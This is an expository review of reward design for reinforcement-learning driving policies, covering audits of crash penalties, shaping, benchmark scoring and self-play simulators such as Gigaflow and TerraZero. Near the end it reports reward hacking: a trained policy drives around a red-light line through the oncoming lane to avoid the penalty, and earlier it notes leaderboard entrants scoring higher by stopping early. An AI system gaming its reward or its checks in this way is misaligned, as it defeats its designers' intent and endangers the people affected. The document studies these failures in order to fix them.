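The 19 papers date from 2017 to 2020. They include every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that Knox and colleagues found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from venues that specialise in driving. The team picked ten for close study and wrote to their authors for missing details. It then applied eight checks:

| Check | Question | Result |
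|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of measuring outcomes? | Yes in 13 of 19, arguably in 2 more |
| Order of preference | Does the reward rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 put a crash above staying parked |
| Tolerance of risk | How often may the car crash before parking scores higher? | 0 of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk 16–17-year-old's |
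| Loopholes | Do trained policies show bad behaviour that earns reward? | One mild case, no catastrophic ones |
| Missing aims | Does the reward leave out something people care about? | Yes in 10 of 10 |
| Redundant aims | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the policy drove well? | Yes in 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit part of the problem's definition? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

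The count of missing aims comes from the journal version, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), and depends on a list of aims that Knox and colleagues drew up. They also had to judge what counts as shaping, since most of the papers do not mention it.

The shaping terms included rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes or not steering straight. Each encourages something that good drivers often do but that is sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

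The reward function that came with the simulator CARLA in 2017 gives the car 1 point per metre of progress, with smaller terms for changes in speed, damage, and driving on the pavement or in the wrong lane. For a one-kilometre trip, Knox and colleagues calculate a return of 1,003 for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked, so crashing scores higher than parking. On their reading of the formula, a total wreck deducts 0.00002 points for damage, which equals the reward for driving 0.02 millimetres.

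In all seven cases, arriving safely still scores higher than crashing, so these rewards do not encourage a car to crash when it can arrive safely. The error matters when the car has to choose between a risky drive and no drive. One of the seven papers is about a racing video game, for which Knox and colleagues consider real safety standards inappropriate. Without it, the count is six of eight.

### How many crashes a reward function tolerates

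The third check calculates the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would give the same average return under a given reward function. Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point.

As an example, take a trip of 10 kilometres that earns 1 point per kilometre, with a penalty *C* for a crash. Arriving returns 10 points, crashing halfway returns 5 − *C*, and staying parked returns 0. If *p* is the probability of arriving, driving and parking are equally good when

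$$10p + (1-p)(5-C) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{C-5}{10}$$

The fraction on the left is the number of completed trips per crash. With *C* = 100, it is 9.5. The car drives 95 kilometres on completed trips and 5 on the trip that ends in the crash, so the reward tolerates one crash every 100 kilometres. In general, the distance is

$$10 \times \frac{C-5}{10} + 5 = C$$

With a reward of 1 point per kilometre, driving and staying parked therefore score the same on average when the penalty *C* equals the number of kilometres per crash, whatever the length of the trip. Setting this break-even point at the US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres requires *C* = 829,000. If *C* is below 5, driving scores higher than staying parked even if the car is certain to crash halfway through the trip.

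The two reward functions that ranked parking above crashing are also lenient about crashes. One, from 2018, trains a car to cross a junction. It deducts 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes four seconds and covers 20 metres. That crossing earns 0.8 points, a crash halfway earns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit earns −1. Trying to cross therefore earns the same on average as waiting when the car crashes once for about every five successful crossings, or once every 110 metres.

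The other is for LeTS-Drive (2019), a system for driving slowly through crowds. Its collision penalty grows with the square of the speed, and its indifference point is 1.02 kilometres per crash. The return for a crash listed in the appendix, −515.71, leaves out the effect of speed, but the 1.02 kilometres figure matches the full formula.

Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. LeTS-Drive's reward function, the strictest of the nine, would reward a car more for driving than for parking even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers.

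Crashes per kilometre is a harsh measure for a car that only crosses junctions or drives through crowds, because an average kilometre of human driving includes long stretches with little danger. But if crashes are counted per crossing instead, the 2018 reward still scores driving above not driving even when one attempt in seven ends in a crash.

The indifference point is the worst crash rate at which driving is still worthwhile, and a trained car may do much better. With *C* = 100, a car that crashes every 1,000 kilometres earns 0.9 points per kilometre after penalties, instead of the 1 point it would earn if it never crashed. Training therefore favours further precautions as long as their drawbacks, such as lost time, take away less than 0.1 points per kilometre. A precaution whose drawbacks take away more than that lowers the return even if it prevents every crash.

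### Would a large penalty teach the car to stay parked?

A designer might object that a realistic crash penalty makes learning impossible. If a policy early in training crashes every 10 kilometres and *C* = 829,000, it loses about 82,900 points per kilometre driven and none while parked. It learns to stand still, which is the right choice at that skill level, and then gets no more driving practice.

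Knox and colleagues reply that training can begin with a policy that already drives fairly well. Designers can also start with a small penalty and raise it as the policy improves. In the example, driving scores higher than parking as long as *C* is smaller than the number of kilometres the car currently drives per crash. The designer could set the penalty at 5 for a beginner and raise it in steps to 829,000.

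In this scheme, the reduced penalty is a temporary form of shaping. The true reward has the full penalty from the start, and the last stage of training uses it unchanged. A penalty that stays small has less and less effect as crashes become rarer. Knox and colleagues left testing their proposal to future work. Raising the penalty slowly also does not remove the noise that a rare, very large penalty adds to the return.

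### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Some kinds of shaping come with a mathematical guarantee. Ng, Harada and Russell published the best-known one, potential-based shaping, in 1999. The designer chooses a function Φ that gives each state a score, called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward whenever the car moves from state *s* to state *s*′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

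The car gains points when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses them when it moves back. Over a drive of *T* steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero in every state where a drive can end, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. This term depends only on where the drive started, so it changes every policy's return from that starting point by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

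Suppose a parked van blocks part of the lane, and the car has to drive one metre off the lane centre for three seconds to pass it. If ordinary shaping deducts the distance from the centre in metres at each of ten steps per second, the car loses about 30 points by passing the van, and the policy may learn to wait behind it or to pass too close. In potential-based shaping, the potential can be minus the distance from the centre. With no discounting, the car then loses 1 point as it moves out and gains 1 as it moves back, so the two cancel. A car that drifts out of its lane by mistake still gets an immediate penalty.

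The method also removes the reward for driving in circles, a well-known loophole in rewards for progress. When a car returns to the same state, its gains and losses cancel, again assuming no discounting.

None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping separated it from the true reward or discussed a guarantee of this kind. Only one, on the racing game, mentioned a harmful effect: the cars did not take the best line because they always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

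Knox warns in the 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that people often overlook the assumptions behind the proof that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. One is that the learner keeps a separate value for each state. A driving policy uses a neural network, in which an adjustment for one state also affects others, so training may not find the best policy even if shaping hasn't changed it. Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistakes in the true reward, such as a crash penalty that is too small.

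### Tuning by trial and error

Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at how it drove, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This may explain why the audit found no catastrophic loopholes, since the designers would have noticed a policy exploiting one and changed the reward to stop it.

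A reward function tuned in this way may work only under the conditions its designers tested. They probably tried each version in short training runs, so a longer run with the final version can produce behaviour they never saw. Comparisons between learning algorithms also become unfair, because the reward suits the one they used for tuning.

Knox describes a later study that tested this on 24 experienced practitioners of reinforcement learning, 92 per cent of whom had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. For the study, they wrote reward functions for a small grid game in which the player needs food and water, and 68 per cent fitted theirs too closely to the conditions they were testing. One participant tried a reward function that gave a standard algorithm an average score of 138,092, but finally chose one that gave the same algorithm 1,031. For 53 per cent of the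 submitted reward functions, the policy that earned the most reward played badly when the food and water were far apart.

Of the participants, 83 per cent rewarded each state according to how desirable it was, without working out how the rewards would add up over time. The designers of the driving rewards may have made the same mistake. A penalty of 100 for hitting a pedestrian is large compared with a reward of 60 for a single step, but small compared with the 36,000 points that CIRL's reward gives for a one-kilometre trip. We can learn little about driving from the percentages, because the game is far simpler and the participants were not designing a safety-critical system.

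The choice of reward terms also affects which information the policy uses. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compares driving policies with the same network design and training data but different rewards. In 50 recorded traffic scenes, the share of attention on the planned route differed by a factor of two between the policies trained with the minimal and complete rewards.

### Reviews since the audit

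Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms in published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They find that none of the four has an industry standard a designer could turn into a formula.

The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, which penalizes a bump at walking pace as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Many progress terms reward speed or distance travelled, so a car can earn reward while driving away from its destination. Nine of the papers leave out comfort. Two penalize hard braking, which may discourage the car from braking in an emergency.

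Abouelazm and colleagues are most critical of how the papers combine these terms. Thirteen papers simply add them up. The review describes this as giving safety and progress the same weight, but the size of each term acts as a weight, so a plain sum can still weight them very unequally. In the 2018 junction reward, which is a plain sum, a collision counts a thousand times as much as a single time step. Nine other papers use explicit weights set by hand. The best values may differ between a motorway and a school street, but none of the reviewed papers adapts its reward to the driving context.

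One alternative is a strict order of priority, in which comfort, for example, counts only when two actions are equally safe. Such an order needs thresholds, because if even a tiny reduction in risk outranked progress, the car would stay parked. One paper in the review uses a strict order and sets the thresholds by hand. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer rulebooks, which rank some rules above others and can leave some pairs unranked. They also propose reward machines, which switch between reward functions when the driving situation changes.

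Five of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely in their 2021 audit are also in the review, so the review does not independently confirm the audit. The review found no systematic method for validating a reward function other than Knox and colleagues' eight checks, which it describes as impractical to carry out by hand for a task as complex as driving.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers work in the CARLA simulator and classifies reward terms by purpose and by how often they apply. It lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a move away from fixed, hand-set weights. *CaRL* (2025), for example, mainly rewards completing the route, and an infraction either ends the drive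 or multiplies the reward by a factor below one.

Small crash penalties are still in use. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) lists a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a collision penalty equal to a random weight between 0 and 3 plus a tenth of the car's speed. At 10 metres per second, the penalty is between 1 and 4. If each drive has one goal, a collision ends the drive and the smaller reward terms are negligible, then driving scores higher on average than parking even with a penalty of 4 and a crash in one drive out of six. The weights vary to teach the policy a range of driving styles, so some leniency is deliberate. But even the most cautious style has a penalty far below what the US crash rate would require.

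### Benchmark scores disagree too

Researchers compare finished policies on public benchmarks, whose scores, like reward functions, combine several aims into one number. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that different benchmarks' scores sometimes contradict each other, for instance about red lights.

CARLA's public leaderboard multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with each infraction. In *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, running a red light multiplies the score by 0.70 and hitting another vehicle multiplies it by 0.60. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* changed the formula, but a single infraction has almost the same effect.

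nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded city driving, has no term for red lights. The nuPlan team, in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), describes its scoring as hand-tuned and an initial proposal. NAVSIM, which also uses recorded scenes, had no such term in its first version either. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), the second version gives a score of zero for running a red light.

| Benchmark | Running a red light | Hitting another vehicle | Hitting a fixed object |
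|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA 2.0 | −30% | −40% | −35% |
| CARLA 2.1 | −29% | −41% | −38% |
| nuPlan | No effect | Score of 0 if at fault | −50% if at fault |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | Score of 0 | Score of 0 if at fault | −50% if at fault |

In nuPlan, a car can score higher by running a red light than by stopping for it. Comfort has a weight of 2 out of 16, so a car that brakes too hard for the light loses 0.125 out of a possible 1 point, and it may lose more for making less progress than the human driver. A car that drives through the light loses nothing unless it hits another vehicle or comes too close to one.

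Knox and colleagues' comparison between crashing and parking can also be applied to benchmark scores. In CARLA, a car that stays parked scores 0 because it completes none of its route. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, the same as one that drives half the route without an infraction and stops. Under version 2.1 of the benchmark, a car that hits ten pedestrians but completes its route still scores 9.

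Entrants in the leaderboard also found that they could score higher by stopping early, so CARLA's organisers introduced version 2.1 in March 2025. Suppose a car hits one vehicle in each quarter of the route. Under version 2.0, it scores 18 if it stops halfway and 13 if it finishes, because each collision multiplies the score by 0.6. Under version 2.1, it scores 21 if it stops halfway and 26 if it finishes.

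The new formula favours continuing when infractions come at a steady rate, but it can still favour stopping if the danger is concentrated near the end. A car that has completed 95 per cent of the route without an infraction scores 95 if it stops there, but 50 if it finishes but hits a pedestrian. People would also want the car to stop in that case.

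## Driving policies trained in simulation without human demonstrations

Several policies trained only with rewards now outscore imitation-trained planners on standard driving benchmarks. Most of them learned through self-play, in which the learning policy also controls the other road users. Slow simulators limited the early attempts. Emerge Lab's *pufferdrive 2.0* reports that policies trained in the Nocturne simulator reached about 80 per cent of their goals without any human data, but that Nocturne ran at about 2,000 steps per second. Gigaflow, a simulator that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple, runs at about 1.2 million steps per second. Its full training run in 2025 took more than a trillion steps and finished in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. A trillion steps would take almost 16 years at Nocturne's speed.

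### How Gigaflow works

Gigaflow builds a simple world from eight synthetic maps from the CARLA simulator, with 136 kilometres of road in total, which it stretches, shears and mirrors into 128 variants. It places up to 150 road users at random positions on a map and gives each one a random destination, with up to three waypoints on the way. Merges and traffic jams arise without scripting because many road users with different destinations share the same roads.

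One policy network controls every road user, including the cyclists and pedestrians, which differ from cars mainly in size and agility. The network has about 3 million adjustable values, and PPO's separate value network has another 3 million. Every 0.3 seconds, each road user receives its own speed and steering angle, the nearby lanes, road edges and stop lines, and the positions, sizes and velocities of up to 20 others, but not their destinations. It then chooses one of 12 actions, which combine four changes in forward acceleration with three in sideways acceleration.

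The reward has nine terms, which cover reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, lane position, speed, reversing, running red lights and elapsed time. At the start of each drive, the program draws most of the weights at random for each road user and gives them to the policy as inputs, a method called reward conditioning. As a result, some road users drive cautiously, others run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Since no road user can see another's weights, the policy must learn to cope with all these driving styles.

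Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also deliberately made some drivers worse. Up to 5 per cent of road users sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at arbitrary moments. The training data excludes these drivers' experience, so the policy learns to avoid them without learning to drive like them.

Training with random weights still requires careful design. Discounting, for example, penalizes waiting. With a hypothetical discount factor of 0.99 per step, a ten-second wait at a red light reduces the value of reaching the goal by 28 per cent, and a one-minute wait by 87 per cent. A policy that often met long red lights might learn to accept the penalty for running them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights in training to ten seconds and removed the time penalty for stationary cars. They found that the trained policy also waited at the much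 longer red lights in the benchmarks.

### Discarding the easy moments

Most driving is uneventful, even in a crowded simulator. When a car follows an empty lane, the value network predicts the return almost perfectly, so the advantage is close to zero and PPO learns almost nothing from that step. Before updating the network, Gigaflow discards every step whose advantage, positive or negative, is smaller than 1 per cent of a running average of the largest advantages. If that average is 50, it drops steps with an advantage between −0.5 and 0.5.

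This filter removes about 80 per cent of the steps and more than doubles the training speed, from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second. It also partly addresses the problem of rare events, because it keeps only the steps in which an action turned out clearly better or worse than usual.

The amount of training explains the rest. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation, equivalent to about 9,500 years of continuous driving. The training cost less than $8,000, at under $5 per million kilometres. Drivers with the average US crash rate would have about 1,900 police-reported crashes over the same distance.

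Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those that started on the right got past the obstruction. After 100 billion steps, or about 90 million kilometres of driving, all the cars got through reliably. They needed the full trillion steps to learn a harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without lights.

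### What the benchmark scores measure

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of them. On nuPlan's standard set of 1,118 scenes, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner. On CARLA, it beat the best expert programs, which, like the policy, receive exact positions. On Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it beat policies trained on that data.

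The policy had 187 collisions in Waymax's 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched them all and judged that in five, the policy was at fault and could have avoided the collision. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with two road users already overlapping. They did not blame the policy for any of its 15 collisions on nuPlan. The developers were judging their own policy, but they published videos of every case.

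The tests are also short. Each nuPlan or Waymax scene covers less than 100 metres, so the nuPlan scenes total less than 112 kilometres and the Waymax scenes less than 4,410. Human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco average one crash every 24,800 kilometres. Unless the scenes are much more dangerous than ordinary driving, benchmarks this short can identify a poor driver but cannot distinguish an average human driver from a much safer one.

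The other cars in these tests are simple as well. In nuPlan's reactive mode, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for acceleration:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed on an empty road, *s* the distance to the car ahead and *s*\* the target distance. The constant *a* is the car's maximum acceleration, and δ is usually 4. A car that follows this formula speeds up on a clear road and slows down as the gap closes. It stays on the centre line of its lane and never hesitates or waves someone through.

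This traffic also explains why recorded human driving scores poorly in the reactive test. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 82.05 for replaying the human driver's path, well below Gigaflow's. The replayed driver cannot respond when the simulated cars depart from the recording, so the gap does not show that Gigaflow drives better than the person did.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

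Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran a longer test of the trained policy in its own simulator. They set every road user's reward weights to favour safety, reduced the random disturbances and let the policy choose actions more often. Cars then averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving.

That is 3.6 times the US average of 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, which the paper gives for reference, and about 120 times the San Francisco figure. Neither ratio shows that the policy is safer than people. The main reason is that all the other road users were copies of the same policy, set to drive safely, so the traffic included no drivers who were drunk, in a hurry or looking at a phone.

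Copies of one policy can also rely on habits that people do not share. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that pure self-play can lead to conventions that work well but are "alien" to human drivers, and they add 30 minutes of human driving data to prevent this. For instance, if every simulated car creeps forward to claim a gap, creeping is safe in the simulator, but a human driver on a real street may not understand it.

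The conditions differ in other ways too. The simulated cars have privileged information about positions and speeds. They average only about 20 kilometres per hour (3 million kilometres in 17.5 years), while the US figure includes motorways. However, people do not report every minor crash to the police, which makes the human record look better than it is.

### Bugs that look like crashes

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that as the policy improved, extremely rare simulator bugs would eventually account for most of its recorded collisions and road departures. Many of the remaining departures happened at gaps in the road surface, some less than a millimetre wide, caused by rounding errors in the map files. The simulator now treats a point within 15 centimetres of the road as still on it.

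The team repeatedly trained policies to a high standard, watched videos of their failures and worked out which came from bad driving and which from bugs in the code. Each round revealed more bugs, and fixing them improved both training and benchmark scores. A simplified version of the simulator, which could train a policy for a single car in under 20 minutes, helped them find faults quickly.

This method finds events that the simulator wrongly counts as failures. It is less suited to finding collisions that the simulator misses, because those never appear among the recorded failures.

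Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that their work "has been conducted entirely in simulation". They add that claims about the physical world would require transferring such a policy to real vehicles, and that sensing must first be modelled much more accurately.

### TerraZero: real maps and planned hazards

Wu and colleagues, at the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition, object that Gigaflow's world is too uniform. Its maps are all variants of a few synthetic towns, its obstacles are plain immobile boxes, and a lorry moves like a large car. Their system, TerraZero, uses real street maps and gives pedestrians, cyclists, cars and lorries different physics. It also adds road users controlled by written rules, including pedestrians who cross the road away from crossings. Construction zones, parked cars and groups of crashed vehicles block parts of the road.

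The planner has about 3.5 million parameters and trained from scratch on 16 graphics processors. TerraZero samples stretches of driving at random, favouring those with large advantages, and then corrects for the resulting bias. Gigaflow instead discards steps below a threshold.

TerraZero's policy scored 94.19 on nuPlan's standard scenes, slightly above Gigaflow. The larger gain came on InterPlan, a benchmark that alters nuPlan scenes to include construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers and difficult lane changes. On InterPlan's 80 official scenes, the policy scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner, which was rule-based, and 42 for PDM-Closed. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the policy scored 95.5 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 67.1 for progress along the route.

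InterPlan's hazards closely match those that TerraZero generates for practice, and Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to this resemblance. The result therefore shows that a policy can learn to handle a type of hazard by practising it, even without a human example. It is weaker evidence about hazards that no engineer thought to add. Before each benchmark, the team also chose the reward weights and vehicle settings that the policy takes as inputs. This needs no retraining, but it lets them fit the driving style to the scoring formula.

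TerraZero also provides evidence on how much real map data matters. Wu and colleagues trained separate policies on different map sources, in shorter runs, and tested each on maps from the other sources. Averaged over the test locations, a policy trained only in five synthetic CARLA towns scored 0.722 for safety, compared with 0.740 for the best policy. A policy trained only on US cities drove almost as realistically in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, as one trained partly there (0.747 against 0.748). No policy had a consistent advantage on maps from its own training source, though each combination was tested on only about 100 scenes, so small differences mean little.

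### SHRED: pedestrians that are not small cars

Gigaflow gives pedestrians the same reward terms and the same kind of steering as cars. In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), also at Applied Intuition, gave cars, pedestrians and cyclists each their own physics, rewards and parts of the network, and trained them together in TerraZero's simulator. Pedestrians lose reward for walking in the road or at unusual speeds, but have no lane to follow. Cyclists have a mild preference for the edge of the lane. A car's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian.

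Chang and colleagues tested SHRED on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which measures how closely simulated road users resemble recorded ones in features such as speed and distance to others. On the 2023 version, recorded human behaviour scores 0.722, and road users that never move score 0.501. Gigaflow scored 0.619 and SHRED 0.631. A version of SHRED that gave all road users the same physics and rewards scored 0.604, so using different ones accounts for SHRED's lead over Gigaflow. TerraZero's own policy for simulating traffic had already scored 0.632.

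SHRED also had the highest InterPlan score in Chang and colleagues' comparison, and did much better than a version trained only among cars. Training among more realistic road users therefore seems to produce better driving policies. However, some of that realism comes from the designers, who wrote their own ideas of how people walk and cycle into the reward.

### DriveZero: from exact positions to cameras

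The policies from Gigaflow, TerraZero and SHRED receive lists of exact positions and cannot use camera images. *DriveZero* (Hao He, Haisong Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, adds a camera-based student, as OPTED does. The student learns to predict the paths of a teacher policy, which receives exact positions and is trained with rewards. Other groups have tried self-play directly from camera images, but rendering an image for every step takes a lot of computation.

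The teacher starts from random values and trains for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, practising in up to 196,608 worlds at once. Each world begins as one of 922,703 recorded scenes from nuPlan, and the teacher then drives for up to 110 steps, or 22 seconds. By default, the teacher controls only its own car, so this is not self-play. The other vehicles follow simple driving rules or repeat their recorded movements.

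The reward at each step is

$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\left(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\right)$$

Here *h* is a penalty for serious events such as a collision, *d* is 1 if such an event ends the drive and 0 otherwise, and *g* is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores *q*, each between 0 and 1, cover safety, traffic rules and comfort. Because the formula multiplies them, a car that scores 0 on one and 1 on the rest earns nothing for that step, while an average would still give it five sixths.

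On nuPlan's standard scenes with reactive traffic, the teacher scored 94.25, or 94.53 with a short search during the drive that compares up to 64 possible actions. Traffic that repeats its recorded movements allows a fairer comparison with the human driver. In that setting, the teacher scored 95.16 without the search, and the replay of the human's driving scored 93.53. On a second, randomly chosen set of scenes, the gap was only half a point.

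Differences this small are hard to interpret across papers. Wu and colleagues list a score of 90.60 on the standard reactive test for CaRL, another planner trained with rewards, while *DriveZero* lists 93.12. The difference between these scores is larger than the gap between Gigaflow and DriveZero's best result.

The camera-based student scored 94.8 on the first version of NAVSIM, the same as the human drivers, and 95.3 with extra simulated scenes. The human drivers scored 100 for both avoiding collisions and staying on the road, while the student scored 99.0 and 99.2. It made up the difference by driving further, scoring 93.1 for progress against their 87.5. Many people would not accept less safety in return for more progress. The student also proposes 64 paths and picks one with a component trained to predict NAVSIM's own scores, which helps on this benchmark in particular.

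HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark with camera images, is a harder test. The version with extra data scored highest overall in the comparison, with 46.6 against 38.5 for the next system, but completed only 54.5 per cent of its routes on average.

*DriveZero* also tests whether the teacher's paths are better for training than human ones. The same student network scored 93.92 on NAVSIM when trained on human paths and 93.61 when trained on the teacher's. The teacher's paths gave the better result, 94.41, only when they also included drives to different goals from the same starting scenes. The teacher's advantage therefore comes from the variety of its examples, which a recording cannot supply because the human driver took only one path.

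Xiaomi has put a version of the teacher, trained with self-play on the company's own recordings, in a small fleet of cars. The policy receives positions from the car's perception system. A demonstration on a crowded city road shows that it can control a real vehicle, but one drive is not enough to estimate how often it would fail.

### OpenGigaflow: an open reproduction

Apple did not release Gigaflow's code, so other researchers could not easily check or extend its results. In December 2026, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released an open version with trained policies, described in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*. The car-parts supplier Valeo, KE:SAI and New York University built this version, which, like Gigaflow, trains only on CARLA maps. Charraut and colleagues report that it matches the benchmark performance of Gigaflow, TerraZero and DriveZero.

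It also trains on one graphics processor instead of eight. With eight recent processors, the simulator runs at 10.5 million steps per second, compared with 2.8 million for TerraZero, although the processors were not the same model. A university group can now repeat the experiment and test different rewards.

### What people still supplied

None of the five systems copied a human driver, but people contributed to all of them in other ways.

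| Human input | Gigaflow | TerraZero | SHRED | DriveZero | OpenGigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | Synthetic towns | Real streets | Real streets | Real streets | Synthetic towns |
| Routes | Random goals | Random goals | Random goals | Goals from the human driver's later positions | Synthetic |
| Traffic-light states | Random timings | Simulated | Simulated | Recorded | Synthetic |
| Logged scenes | None | None | None | 922,703 | None |
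| Pretrained vision models | None | None | None | Four | None |
| Hand-written reward | Nine terms | Similar to Gigaflow's | Separate for cars, pedestrians and cyclists | Penalties, goal bonus and six scores | Based on Gigaflow's |

These systems used no labelled data for the driving decision itself, meaning that no training example contained a steering angle or path that a person had chosen as the right answer. The claim holds more broadly for Gigaflow and OpenGigaflow, which also used no recordings of real traffic.

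Maps, however, contain a kind of label, because they mark the road edges, lane directions and stop lines that the reward depends on. A synthetic town's design already includes these, but for a real city somebody has to survey the streets and check the result. Wu and colleagues note that TerraZero cannot use regions without such detailed maps.

DriveZero comes closest to a complete driving system and uses the most human input. Its training goals are places that the human driver in the recording went on to reach. The teacher receives these goals as inputs and earns a bonus for reaching them, so it learns by itself how to get there, but the human has already shown that they are worth reaching. The human's position also affects the simulated traffic, because a vehicle that appears partway through a recording enters the simulation only if the teacher's car is within 5 metres of where the human's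 car was at that moment.

DriveZero's student learned to drive from camera images without copying human driving, but its training still depended on labels. Its image-processing network learned by imitating four existing vision models, without boxes around cars or outlines of lanes. One of those models, SAM, had learned partly from object outlines that people drew. The teacher also needs annotations showing where the surrounding road users and lanes are in every recorded frame to produce a path for the student to copy. The other four systems avoided such annotations by leaving perception out.

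## Reward errors found in trained drivers, and attempts to repair them

Knox and colleagues checked reward formulas on paper. Another way to find errors is to train a policy with a reward and watch how it drives. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) did this at the University of Tartu in Estonia, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They followed Gigaflow's method, using the open simulator PufferDrive. They chose a map of Tartu, with 436 kilometres of lanes, because they eventually want to drive a real car there.

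Each simulated drive lasts 20 to 40 seconds, at ten steps per second, in a square of 200 by 200 metres. One policy controls 32 vehicles, which share the square with stationary vehicles and pedestrians who follow fixed paths. The reward has eight terms. In the table, *C* is a weight that the program draws at random for each vehicle, and *v* is the speed in metres per second.

| Term | Points | Range of *C* |
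|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | None |
| Hitting another vehicle | −*C*(1 + 0.1*v*) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road edge | −*C*(1 + 0.1*v*) | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a red stop line | −*C* | 0 to 1 |
| Acceleration above 3 m/s², per step | −*C* | 0 to 0.01 |
| Distance from the lane centre, per step | *C* times a score for closeness | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
| Angle to the lane, per step | *C* times a score for alignment | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
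| Moving along the road at 2.5 m/s or more, per step | Up to +0.00025 | None |

For the tests, the team set every weight to its maximum. Their two policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on three CARLA benchmarks, where Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99. The team then watched recordings of the failures to find their causes.

These errors, and some from other studies, fall into four types. A reward can lack a necessary term, measure something other than what its designer meant (a wrong proxy), or give a term the wrong weight. The training conditions can also differ from the test conditions.

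### Red lights: a wrong proxy and a mismatch

The Tartu simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. A car loses points if its outline touches the line while the line is red. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA by one of their policies, a Transformer, the type of network used in language models. In about 16 per cent of them, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. This is reward hacking, because touching the line was a proxy for entering the junction on red, and the policy learned to enter without touching it.

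The other 84 per cent occurred because CARLA and the training reward define running a red light differently. These cars had crossed the line before the light turned red but had not yet fully entered the junction, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training reward does not. The benchmark score alone does not distinguish these cases from the far more dangerous ones in the oncoming lane.

Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. This would remove the advantage of using the oncoming lane. But a car that entered on green should clear the junction after the light changes, so the penalty needs an exception for such cars and a definition of when a car has entered.

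Gigaflow had very few red-light violations, although Sisask and colleagues believe that its reward treats traffic lights in much the same way as the Tartu Transformer's. A loophole therefore does not always lead to reward hacking. Gigaflow's network was about ten times as large and trained on about 9,500 years of driving, compared with 57 years for the Tartu Transformer. The experiments do not show which of these differences explains Gigaflow's lower number of violations.

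### Stop lines and pedestrians: missing terms

The Tartu map marks stop signs and yield signs with the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common in the city, and a car should stop at one only if it has to give way, so the team did not penalize crossing these lines. As a result, the reward had no penalty for running a stop sign.

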